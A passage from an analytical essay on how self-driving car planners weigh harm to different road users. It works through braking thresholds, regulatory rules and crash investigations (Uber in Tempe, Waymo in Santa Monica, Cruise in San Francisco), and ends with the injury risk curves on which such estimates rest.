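So nobody can condemn a planner on the basis of one street, but comparing streets can reveal mistakes. Suppose a car's speeds imply that preventing a death is worth $1 million at one crossing and $100 million at another. The same small extra delay would then prevent 100 times as many deaths at the first crossing as at the second. The car could save lives without a longer journey by slowing down a little more at the first and a little less at the second. Engineers can't find such mistakes unless they estimate harm.

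### The same penalty for every collision

A planner that penalises all collisions equally also has an exchange rate between deaths. Suppose that a collision with a pedestrian kills the pedestrian with probability 0.1, while a collision with another vehicle kills an occupant with probability 0.001. If each collision costs $P$ penalty points, the penalty per expected death is

$$\frac{P}{0.1} = 10P \ \text{for a pedestrian}, \qquad \frac{P}{0.001} = 1{,}000P \ \text{for an occupant}$$

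The planner therefore weights the occupant's death 100 times as heavily as the pedestrian's. If a new setting replaced 1,000 vehicle collisions with 999 pedestrian collisions, the software would record a small improvement, even though expected deaths would rise from 1 to about 100.

The probabilities here are invented, and including injuries or additional occupants would change the ratio. But the equal penalty is realistic, since the NAVSIM score penalizes collisions with all road users equally. Giving everyone's death the same weight would require different penalties for different kinds of collision, so a designer who wants to be neutral between people needs some idea of how often each kind kills.

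### A price list for seeing the traffic light

The risk weights in Google's other patent come from an ordinary traffic problem. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe a car stopped behind a large truck that partly blocks its view of the traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better. To decide, it multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability:

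| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses other information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
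| A right turn becomes harder | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

Without a planned turn, the penalties total 8 points. The patent assigns 100 points to full knowledge of the light for deciding when to go, and another 50 for software that points the camera elsewhere while the light is red. Moving over raises the chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%, which is worth 30% of 150, or 45 points. That exceeds the penalties by 37, so the car moves. If it plans to turn right, the penalties total 58, so it stays where it is.

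With these numbers, hitting a pedestrian counts as much as 2,000 awkward right turns. The car would still change lanes if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were nearly 38 times as high, or about 1 in 2,600. Teller and Lombrozo offer the figures only as examples, and the benefit isn't all convenience, because reading a traffic light correctly can prevent a crash. Even so, 1 in 2,600 is far too high a risk to take for a better view. This calculation takes a minute because the weights are in a table, but the same mistake would be much harder to find in a neural network.

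The weight on hitting a pedestrian is five times the weight on a head-on crash. This would give each death equal weight only if hitting a pedestrian were five times as likely to kill someone.

### Braking for something that may not be there

Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect a likely collision. Sensors make mistakes, so designers have to decide how likely a collision must appear before the car brakes. If they set that threshold too low, the car will sometimes stop for a shadow, and the car behind may run into it. Raising the threshold reduces these false stops, but the car will then hit some people it could have missed.

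Let $q$ be the probability that there really is a person ahead, $M$ the harm from failing to brake for that person, and $F$ the harm from braking for nothing. Braking does less expected harm when $qM > (1-q)F$, so the threshold is

$$q^* = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If hitting a pedestrian kills with probability 0.1, and one unnecessary hard stop in 10,000 leads to a death, the system should brake when it is only 0.1% sure that a pedestrian is ahead. A designer who requires 50% treats an unnecessary stop as being as bad as hitting a pedestrian. In this example, that gives a death from a false alarm 1,000 times the weight of a death from a missed pedestrian.

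In practice, a threshold of 0.1% would probably be far too low. Drivers would switch off a system that kept stopping for shadows, and another tenth of a second of sensor data often shows whether there is anything to stop for. Both facts justify a higher threshold, but they do so by changing the estimated harm of stopping and of not stopping.

False alarms are dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Truckers have also said that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends set off false alarms. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false alarm on a snowy Michigan highway that makes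 a truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median.

Missed detections also kill people. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new cars to avoid contact with vehicles and pedestrians in specified tests, and also covers false activation. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' association replied that the standard would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety, and challenged it in court.

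In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current systems performed poorly in tests at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. If the regulator's estimate is right, two years of the standard would save at least 720 lives, provided that carmakers could meet it by 2029. The regulator doubts that they could. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* adds that the regulator is open to evidence that unexpected braking is dangerous.

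### One death in ten million hours

European rules on braking contain a similar trade. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor of an automated bus, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) assumes that such a bus brakes at no more than 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, but allows for 6 m/s² when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the bus has to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in at least 1.9 s before a collision. The threshold is 0.94 s for an automated vehicle whose passengers are all belted. The Commission is willing to risk more falls inside the bus to protect a pedestrian or cyclist than to protect someone in a car. The braking figures contain no harm term, but they make little sense without a judgement about who would get hurt.

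A footnote in the same regulation suggests an overall limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, for an automated vehicle to go on the market. The Commission based this on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show an equivalent absence of unreasonable risk. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would reach ten million hours in 100 days, so it could kill three or four people a year and still meet the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected society to demand a rate 100 times lower.

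This figure also means that the 1.8-second calculation does not justify slowing down everywhere for a car that only just meets the criterion. Such a car would have a two-in-ten-billion chance of causing a death on an average 100 m at 50 km/h. Even if slowing to 40 km/h removed all of that risk, the delay, which costs one cent, would be worthwhile only if a life were worth at least $50 million. The official American value is lower, and supports slowing down only on stretches where doing so removes at least three and a half times the average risk, such as a street lined with vans.

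The criterion counts total deaths, regardless of who dies. A manufacturer could satisfy it by making passengers much safer and pedestrians somewhat less safe, which is the same problem that bull bars pose.

### Whether a constraint has a price

Supporters of RSS could reply that their car never makes such trades, because its minimum gap is a constraint that the planner can't shorten to save time. This is true while the car is driving, but somebody chose the numbers in the gap formula. Assuming harder braking shortened the gap at 72 km/h from 40 m to 22 m. If every car is 5 m long, a lane at that speed can then carry about 2,700 cars an hour instead of 1,600. The shorter gap makes room for those extra 1,100 cars, but it also leads to a collision whenever a car brakes less well than the designers assumed. In optimisation, the gain from loosening a constraint by one unit is called its shadow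 price. A maximum acceptable risk, like the one in the Munich planner, also has a shadow price, but it is at least a limit defined in terms of harm.

Constraints still have an advantage that this objection tends to leave out. Himmelreich considers cars with personal settings, in which a passenger who is late for a meeting might pay to override safety features. If the car's design puts a weight on delay, the company could simply raise that weight. A fixed limit keeps the same gap for every passenger, however much they would pay. That is a good reason to use limits, but it doesn't help anyone decide what the limits should be.

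### Foreseeing deaths and choosing victims

Another reply is that foreseeing a death is different from selecting a victim. An engineer who sets a speed of 50 km/h knows that somebody will eventually die who would have lived at 40, and a government that builds a motorway knows that somebody will eventually die on it, but neither chooses who will be hit.

In *The problem with the trolley problem*, Beard rejects this kind of distinction for cars because they have no intentions. On that view, a machine that harms someone and one that lets someone come to harm are morally equivalent. But the machine's designers do have intentions, and we can ask whether they meant to cause an injury or only expected one.

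But this question doesn't separate the cases in the way the reply needs. When a car swerves into the oncoming lane to spare a cyclist, the oncoming driver's injury doesn't help protect the cyclist. It is a foreseen side effect, just like a death caused by a higher speed. The swerve seems worse because the car has detected both people and moves the danger from one to the other. Setting a speed years in advance does neither, and a lower speed usually makes almost everyone near the road safer.

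Some everyday settings fail this test, though. The car between the truck and the small car has detected both vehicles and moves towards one of them as a result. The risk is tiny compared with that of a swerve, and that difference matters a great deal, but both choices redirect danger. Anyone who objects to the swerve for that reason should at least want a justification for the lane position.

### Statistical and identified lives

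People will spend far more to rescue a particular person than to prevent one death among strangers. Goodall warns that a value of $9.4 million per statistical life doesn't entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill somebody, and that most people wouldn't use it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. A defender of collision avoidance could therefore accept every calculation that trades statistical lives to set a speed, as road authorities always have, and still object to a planner that would trade an identified life, such as that of the cyclist in front of the vehicle.

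It is hard to say whether the cyclist's life is identifiable or statistical. The planner represents the cyclist as an object with a position, a speed and a type, but for the engineers who wrote the software years earlier, the cyclist was one of thousands of possible people. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, whom Roff quotes, observes that trolley cases usually involve one individual who chooses once, with identifiable victims nearby, and that the question of what would happen if the same principle applied to a large number of cases rarely comes up. A car company does choose for a large number of cases, so all the lives are statistical when it writes the rule.

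When the car applies the rule, however, one person bears a 90% chance of being hit. Goodall suggests making the weight of a death rise faster than its probability, so that near-certain deaths count disproportionately. This matches the intuition about the miners, but it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a planner squares each person's probability of dying and adds up the results. One person with a 50% chance scores 0.25, while 50 people with a 5% chance each together score 0.125. The planner chooses the second option, with an expected 2.5 deaths instead of 0.5. A gentler curve would add fewer expected deaths, and a cap on the risk to any one person would be easier to explain.

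### Who makes the trade

The strongest reply concerns who has the authority to decide. Himmelreich argues that trolley cases are about one person's moral answer, but a society that disagrees deeply about morality needs a political one. Regulators have procedures for reaching political answers. Beard notes that they have long set safety limits on things ranging from railway track to new medicines, and that they require aeroplanes to be much safer than cars. They also set casualty limits for rocket launches.

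A recent American case shows what doing this in public involves. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's in its analyses. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the agency adopted the approach in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026, returning to one value for all ages. The withdrawal notice (CPSC, 2026) cites public comments on the draft, including one from the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the proposal. People can disagree with either policy, but the number was public and they could argue about it.

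Nobody outside a robotaxi company has a comparable chance to object to its following distance or braking threshold. This is a serious complaint about companies making such trades, but neither adding a harm model to the car nor leaving one out would resolve it, because the company chooses the settings either way. It would help if companies published the settings and the injury estimates behind them, which they can do whether or not the car calculates injuries as it drives.

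A car's trade-offs are easier to examine when they are explicit numbers. According to Goodall, one advantage of risk management is that investigators could request a car's calculations after a crash and trace why it acted as it did. If a learned planner has no such numbers, a regulator would have to infer its trade-offs from its behavior, for example by making a simulated street gradually more dangerous and recording when the car slows down.

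## What the system should do when a collision cannot be avoided

When every available path ends in a collision, a planner that penalises all collisions equally chooses between them using other criteria, such as comfort. Suppose its cost function adds 1,000 points for any collision and one point of discomfort for each m/s² of braking. While a clear path exists, the car brakes as hard as necessary to avoid a collision. Once a collision is certain, braking at 8 m/s² scores 1,008 and coasting scores 1,000, so the car coasts into the person ahead.

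The more careful versions of each position avoid this. RSS, the duty-of-care rule and a planner that minimises expected harm all keep the car braking when it can no longer stop in time. But a company has tested something close to the bare version on a public road.

### Braking too late to stop

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes without assigning legal blame, reconstructed this one from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph shortly before 10 pm. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

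| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
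| 1.2 | 43 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, with no room left to steer around, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Handed over control as the human operator turned the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who intended to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered them.

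Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When a hazard called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking force to build up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked to the limit; otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, and the NTSB concluded that this made testing on public roads more dangerous.

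The braking threshold from the previous section, $F/(F+M)$, shows what was wrong with this. If braking has value only when it prevents the collision, then $M$, the harm of failing to brake for a person, drops to zero once the car cannot stop in time. The threshold then becomes 100%, so the car will not brake hard however likely it is that a person is ahead.

How much would braking have achieved? The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. It was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a planned turn. Starting from there, and assuming that the brakes responded at once, the impact speeds would have been roughly as follows:

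| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time (7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³) | 31 mph |
| The same maximum, building at 20 m/s³ | 22 mph |
| All the grip the road offered (9 m/s²), building at 20 m/s³ | 13 mph |

The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered about as much as the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised that limit to 20 m/s³ and had the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the change would have worked at 45 mph.

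These figures also leave out that braking delays the car's arrival, which may give the person time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking would have handled 20 variations of the woman's movement. Uber had switched this braking off to prevent interference between the two systems. It would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. In the simulation, the car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but it shows how braking can prevent a collision even when the car can't stop in time.

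A harm model would not have helped for most of those 5.6 seconds. If the software predicts that a person will stay out of the car's path, it calculates an expected harm close to zero, however severe a collision would be. Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software that kept track of objects when their classification changed and allowed for people crossing mid-block. That version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. In the last 1.2 seconds, the car needed only a rule to brake as hard as possible for anything it was about to hit.

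Still, designers who gave any weight to severity are unlikely to have written Uber's rule. The defence of Uber's designers is that a person was supposed to handle emergencies. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has no operator who could step in this way.

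### Speed before the emergency

A Waymo car braked hard when it hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

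Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the child at under 6 mph. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14, so this is a large difference for the child. The difference is also plausible, because if both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the human would only have to start braking about a quarter of a second later to hit her at 14 mph.

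Both speeds come from Waymo. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) also lists 6 mph, but it reproduces a report that Waymo filed. The NTSB findings give no impact speed.

The comparison also leaves out the choice that mattered most. It takes the approach as given and asks who would have reacted faster. But braking over a fixed distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed wherever it starts, so Waymo's figures also show what a slower approach would have done:

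$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - (17^2 - 6^2) = v_0^2 - 253$$

Here $v_0$ is the approach speed in mph. At 15 mph, $v_0^2$ is 225, which is less than 253, so the car would have stopped before reaching the girl. This assumes the car brakes equally hard from the same point, which slightly understates the benefit of a lower speed, because a slower car also travels less distance while it reacts.

Waymo's car was well within the 25 mph speed limit where it hit her, though it had left a school zone with a 15 mph limit about 40 feet earlier. But five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). As of March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

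Once the girl was in the road, the car braked, as every position in this debate would require. A harm model could have helped only before that, by making the planner drive more slowly past a line of cars that might hide children. The fourth RSS rule, which requires caution where visibility is limited, could have done the same, as could an instruction to stay at 15 mph near schools at drop-off time. Engineers who say that good driving keeps a car out of dilemmas can fairly cite this crash as an example, although the car was going 2 mph too fast because of the kind of rule they favor, a speed chosen in advance.

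A system doesn't need to estimate injury to follow a simple rule such as staying behind a school bus with its red lights flashing, but it still has to follow the rule reliably. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA began reviewing a software fix meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing these buses, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

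### What regulators require

The European Commission's 2022 regulation already requires an automated vehicle to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise the risk to its occupants and other road users, taking into account their vulnerability. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h.

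When someone crosses faster than that and the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch from avoidance to mitigation only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes occupants and other road users safer. The regulation's example is giving braking priority over another manoeuvre. Davnall would approve of the example, but the manufacturer still has to prove the benefit. It can't do that by counting collisions, because a collision will happen either way. It has to show that people would be hurt less, which requires some estimate of harm even if the car never calculates one.

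A different rule applies when something hides the pedestrian or cyclist until the last moment. The vehicle must then reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. The table applies this to the running example, to Waymo's figures and to an invented car travelling at 60 km/h:

| Case | Before braking (km/h) | At impact (km/h) | Reduction (km/h) | At least 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist between the vans, braking in lane | 50 | 21 | 29 | Yes |
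| The same, with brakes 0.2 s slower to act | 50 | 32 | 18 | No |
| Santa Monica | 27 | 10 | 18 | No |
| A faster car | 60 | 40 | 20 | Yes |

A car that slows by 20 km/h and hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h passes, while one that slows by less and hits a child at 10 km/h fails. Waymo gave the impact speed in the second case only as "under 6 mph", and the car would pass if it was below about 4.6 mph. The rule is European, so it doesn't apply in California, and it is meant for approving vehicle types, not judging individual crashes. Even so, it is an odd way to protect people. Losing 20 km/h takes about 0.7 s at 8 m/s², whatever the starting speed, so the rule mostly tests how quickly the vehicle detects someone and brakes. That is useful to know, but a limit on impact speed would be just as easy to measure on a test track and much more closely related to whether the pedestrian survives.

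The rule does discourage very high speeds past hidden crossings. With the running example's reaction time and braking, a car travelling faster than about 58 km/h could not slow by 20 km/h before reaching the cyclist 14 m ahead. But the regulation doesn't fix the distance at which the hidden person appears. It suggests the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, as guidance, and the result depends heavily on which test the authorities use.

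The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, leaves these provisions unchanged but makes an exception for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Such a car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut into it. This rule writes the collision-only position into law, and it is workable because the cars may not exceed 30 km/h and can go slower. If a child could step out 3 m ahead, a car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s² has to stay below about 16 km/h. Such an absolute rule would bring traffic on a main road almost to a standstill.

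In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which use broader wording. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come as two parallel texts under separate treaties of 1958 and 1998, so that countries with different approval systems can use the same technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

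*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the central wording of the draft UN Regulation. The system "shall not cause a collision", and when it can't avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". The adopted version seems to keep this wording, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the changes made between April and adoption were mostly editorial, apart from some to data recording and to what the system does when it can't continue driving.

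The first clause resembles the aim of RSS, since it forbids causing collisions but doesn't promise that none will occur. The second treats a slow impact as better than a fast one, so it covers more than the number of collisions. Uber's 2018 software would not have met it. But the rules set no figure for how much mitigation is enough. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer could presumably support its safety case with an injury model or with impact speeds alone.

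According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, automated vehicles will have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. After Santa Monica, it matters whether "competent" means only reacting well or also slowing down near a school. Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, it won't take effect at all. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after its article.

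### After the impact

A car can also make an injury worse after the collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it drove on, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

Cruise explained why in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA that November. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that reviewed the crash for the company's lawyers, found that one of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

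A harm model would have used the same faulty information. Because the software did not register a person under the car, the model would have put the expected harm of driving to the kerb at about zero. Better perception would have prevented the dragging. So would a rule that the car stays put after any collision with a person, or any it can't explain, until a human has checked. Neither would have prevented the first impact, which the robotaxi had very little time to avoid.

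There is a reason not to stay put after every bump, because a stationary car in a traffic lane blocks ambulances and may be hit from behind. Some invented numbers show how the two dangers compare. Suppose that waiting for a human to check carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that another vehicle hits the car, with a harm of 0.05, and that driving off with someone underneath causes a harm of 0.5. Moving does less expected harm only if the probability $q$ that someone is there satisfies

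$$q < \frac{0.001 \times 0.05}{0.5} = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. A car that has just lost track of a pedestrian in front of it can't be anywhere near that sure. So an engineer who thinks about harm would arrive at the simple rule, and the car could follow it without estimating injuries.

European law comes close to requiring this but leaves a gap. After an accident, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the vehicle to aim to stop and reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stationary state. But the manoeuvre that brings it to that condition is supposed to end in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, and Cruise's software was also moving the car out of traffic. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that it is in a safe state. Self-checks alone are therefore enough, and a car's brakes, steering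 and sensors can all be working while someone is trapped beneath it. The new valet parking rules have a similar weakness. They require a car to go directly to a minimal risk condition when it sustains "recognised damage", but running over a person may not cause damage the car can recognise.

In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl walked to the kerb, and a remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services. The worker later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is reviewing this response as well, but a person was involved before the car moved again, which did not happen in San Francisco.

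## How well a machine can estimate harm to people

The harm figures in the running example, such as 0.10 for a cyclist hit at 21 km/h, are invented. Gerdes doubts that a car could calculate the real ones in time. Researchers can test part of that doubt by checking how well crash records predict injury, what the car can see, how fast its computer is, and whether the remaining error would change what the car does.

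### From crash records to a curve

An injury risk curve gives the probability that an impact at a certain speed injures someone at least as badly as a chosen threshold. To fit one, researchers need a set of crashes with a speed $v_i$ and an outcome $s_i$ for each, where $s_i$ is 1 if the injury reached the threshold and 0 if it didn't. They assume that the probability $p(v)$ follows a logistic curve, as in the Munich planner, and look for the two constants of that curve, $a$ and $b$, that make the recorded outcomes most probable:

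$$\max_{a,b} \prod_i p(v_i)^{s_i}\,(1 - p(v_i))^{1 - s_i}$$

*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits injury curves to German crash data using a product with one factor for each crash. If the curve predicts a probability $p$ of the injury, the factor is $p$ for a crash that caused it and $1 - p$ for one that didn't. A curve that predicted injury for everyone would therefore fit badly.

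*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) uses 202 US crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Monfort and Mueller work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Most of the table's figures come from IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024). The death figures for 15, 25 and 30 mph are calculated from two points on the published curve. "Serious" means grade 3 or above on the medical scale that the Munich planner uses, and includes deaths.

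| Impact speed | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 10% | under 1% |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 18% | 1% |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% | about 3% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 50% | about 8% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 67% | 19% |

The risk of death at different impact speeds shows how much the braking that Uber's software withheld in Tempe could have mattered. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, a speed at which an average adult has roughly a one-in-three chance of dying. Without the delay, braking within Uber's own limits could have slowed the car to 31 mph, at which the chance is under one in ten. At 22 mph it is under one in fifty.

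On this curve, each extra km/h multiplies the odds of serious injury by 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.13. The uncertainty compounds, so over 10 km/h the odds rise by a factor of 2.6, with a range from 2.0 to 3.4. It matters most far from the sample's average speed of 43 km/h. At 21 km/h the central estimate of serious injury is 8%, and varying only the slope within its interval gives a range from 4% to 13%. The invented 0.10 for the cyclist falls inside that range, although the curve is for pedestrians.

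Some of the error comes from the impact speeds, which most crash records lack. California's crash data contain no estimated speed at impact, according to the state transportation commission's study of vehicle weight, which Glantz (2026) quotes in a letter to the commission. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct it. For most of Monfort and Mueller's crashes, experts ran simulations at different speeds until the simulated body moved and landed as the physical evidence indicated. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Injury Case Reconstruction through Data Fusion and Machine Learning*, reconstructed four crashes using both machine learning and physics, and the resulting speeds differed by 9 km/h on average. On the American curve, an error of 9 km/h at 40 km/h changes the estimated risk of serious injury from 33% to either 18% or 53%. Random errors of this kind also tend to flatten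 a fitted curve, which makes slow impacts look more dangerous than they are and fast ones less dangerous.

Another problem is that nobody reports a crash in which the pedestrian walks away. The German database contains only crashes that caused at least a slight injury, so a curve fitted to it without correction starts too high. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, add estimated non-injury crashes to correct for this. Monfort and Mueller reweighted their sample to match national figures. In the journal version, which Glantz attached to the letter, the 54 crashes with injuries of grade 4 or 5 count as about 5, while the 39 with minor injuries count as 94. The curve would be badly wrong without these weights, but they make it depend heavily on how well the national figures capture minor crashes.

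Risk curves also differ between places and decades. The speed at which 10% of struck pedestrians die is 39 km/h in an analysis of American crashes from the 1990s, 50 km/h in Monfort and Mueller's new analysis and 56 km/h in German data. At 39 km/h, the new curve gives a risk of 2% or 3%, about a quarter of the older estimate. Monfort and Mueller attribute most of the gap with Germany to taller American vehicles, because their curve for an ordinary car nearly matches the German one.

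### What a car can see, and what it can't

The planner has good information about the inputs that matter most. It measures its own speed accurately and can estimate the other party's speed and direction, and whether that party is on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle. It needs no sensors for the height of its own bonnet, which makes a large difference at higher speeds. In the American sample, a pedestrian hit at 35 mph has a 52% chance of serious injury if the vehicle is the median car and a 91% chance if it is the median pickup, whose front end is 13 inches higher. At 15 mph the chances are 9% and 11%. A robotaxi company can therefore reduce harm to pedestrians by choosing a low vehicle, whatever planner it uses.

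Frailty is much harder for a machine to detect. By the published formula, a 30-year-old hit at 40 km/h has a 25% chance of serious injury and an 80-year-old has a 59% chance. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the effect of age means the odds could rise by a factor of between 1.6 and 18 over those 50 years. Monfort and Mueller found no meaningful difference between men and women.

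Cameras also can't reliably tell how many people are inside another car, where they are sitting or whether they are wearing seat belts. A pedestrian's injuries may depend on what happens after the first contact. Tall vehicles tend to throw a pedestrian forward and may then run over them, while lower ones more often roll them onto the bonnet. A simulation study covered in *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) found that evasive manoeuvres increased the sideways forces on the head. An injury curve based only on speed would leave out this effect, so it may make swerving look slightly safer than it is.

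A planner that can't tell whether a pedestrian is 30 or 80 can still estimate harm by using the average, which already reflects how often cars hit people of each age. The average is unreliable when the people near the car differ from those in the data. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 because a child's height changes where the vehicle strikes the body. Their curve therefore doesn't apply to the nine-year-old in Santa Monica, and there would be no good reason to trust an estimate based on it outside a school.

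### When an error changes the choice

Suppose that braking in the running example leaves the cyclist with a harm of $H$ and that a failed swerve doubles it, as in the original figures. The other probabilities and harms stay the same. The total risk is then

- $0.9H$ for braking in lane (A)
- $0.1H + 0.09$ for the oncoming lane (B)
- $0.04H + 0.02$ for the empty van (C)

The table uses the low, central and high values of the American curve at 21 km/h:

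| Harm to the cyclist, $H$ | A. Brake | B. Oncoming lane | C. Empty van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.094 | 0.022 |
| 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.023 |
| 0.13 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.025 |

The van is best in every row. Braking would be better only if $H$ were below 0.023, which is well outside the interval, so a planner could be off by a factor of three in its estimate for the cyclist and still choose correctly.

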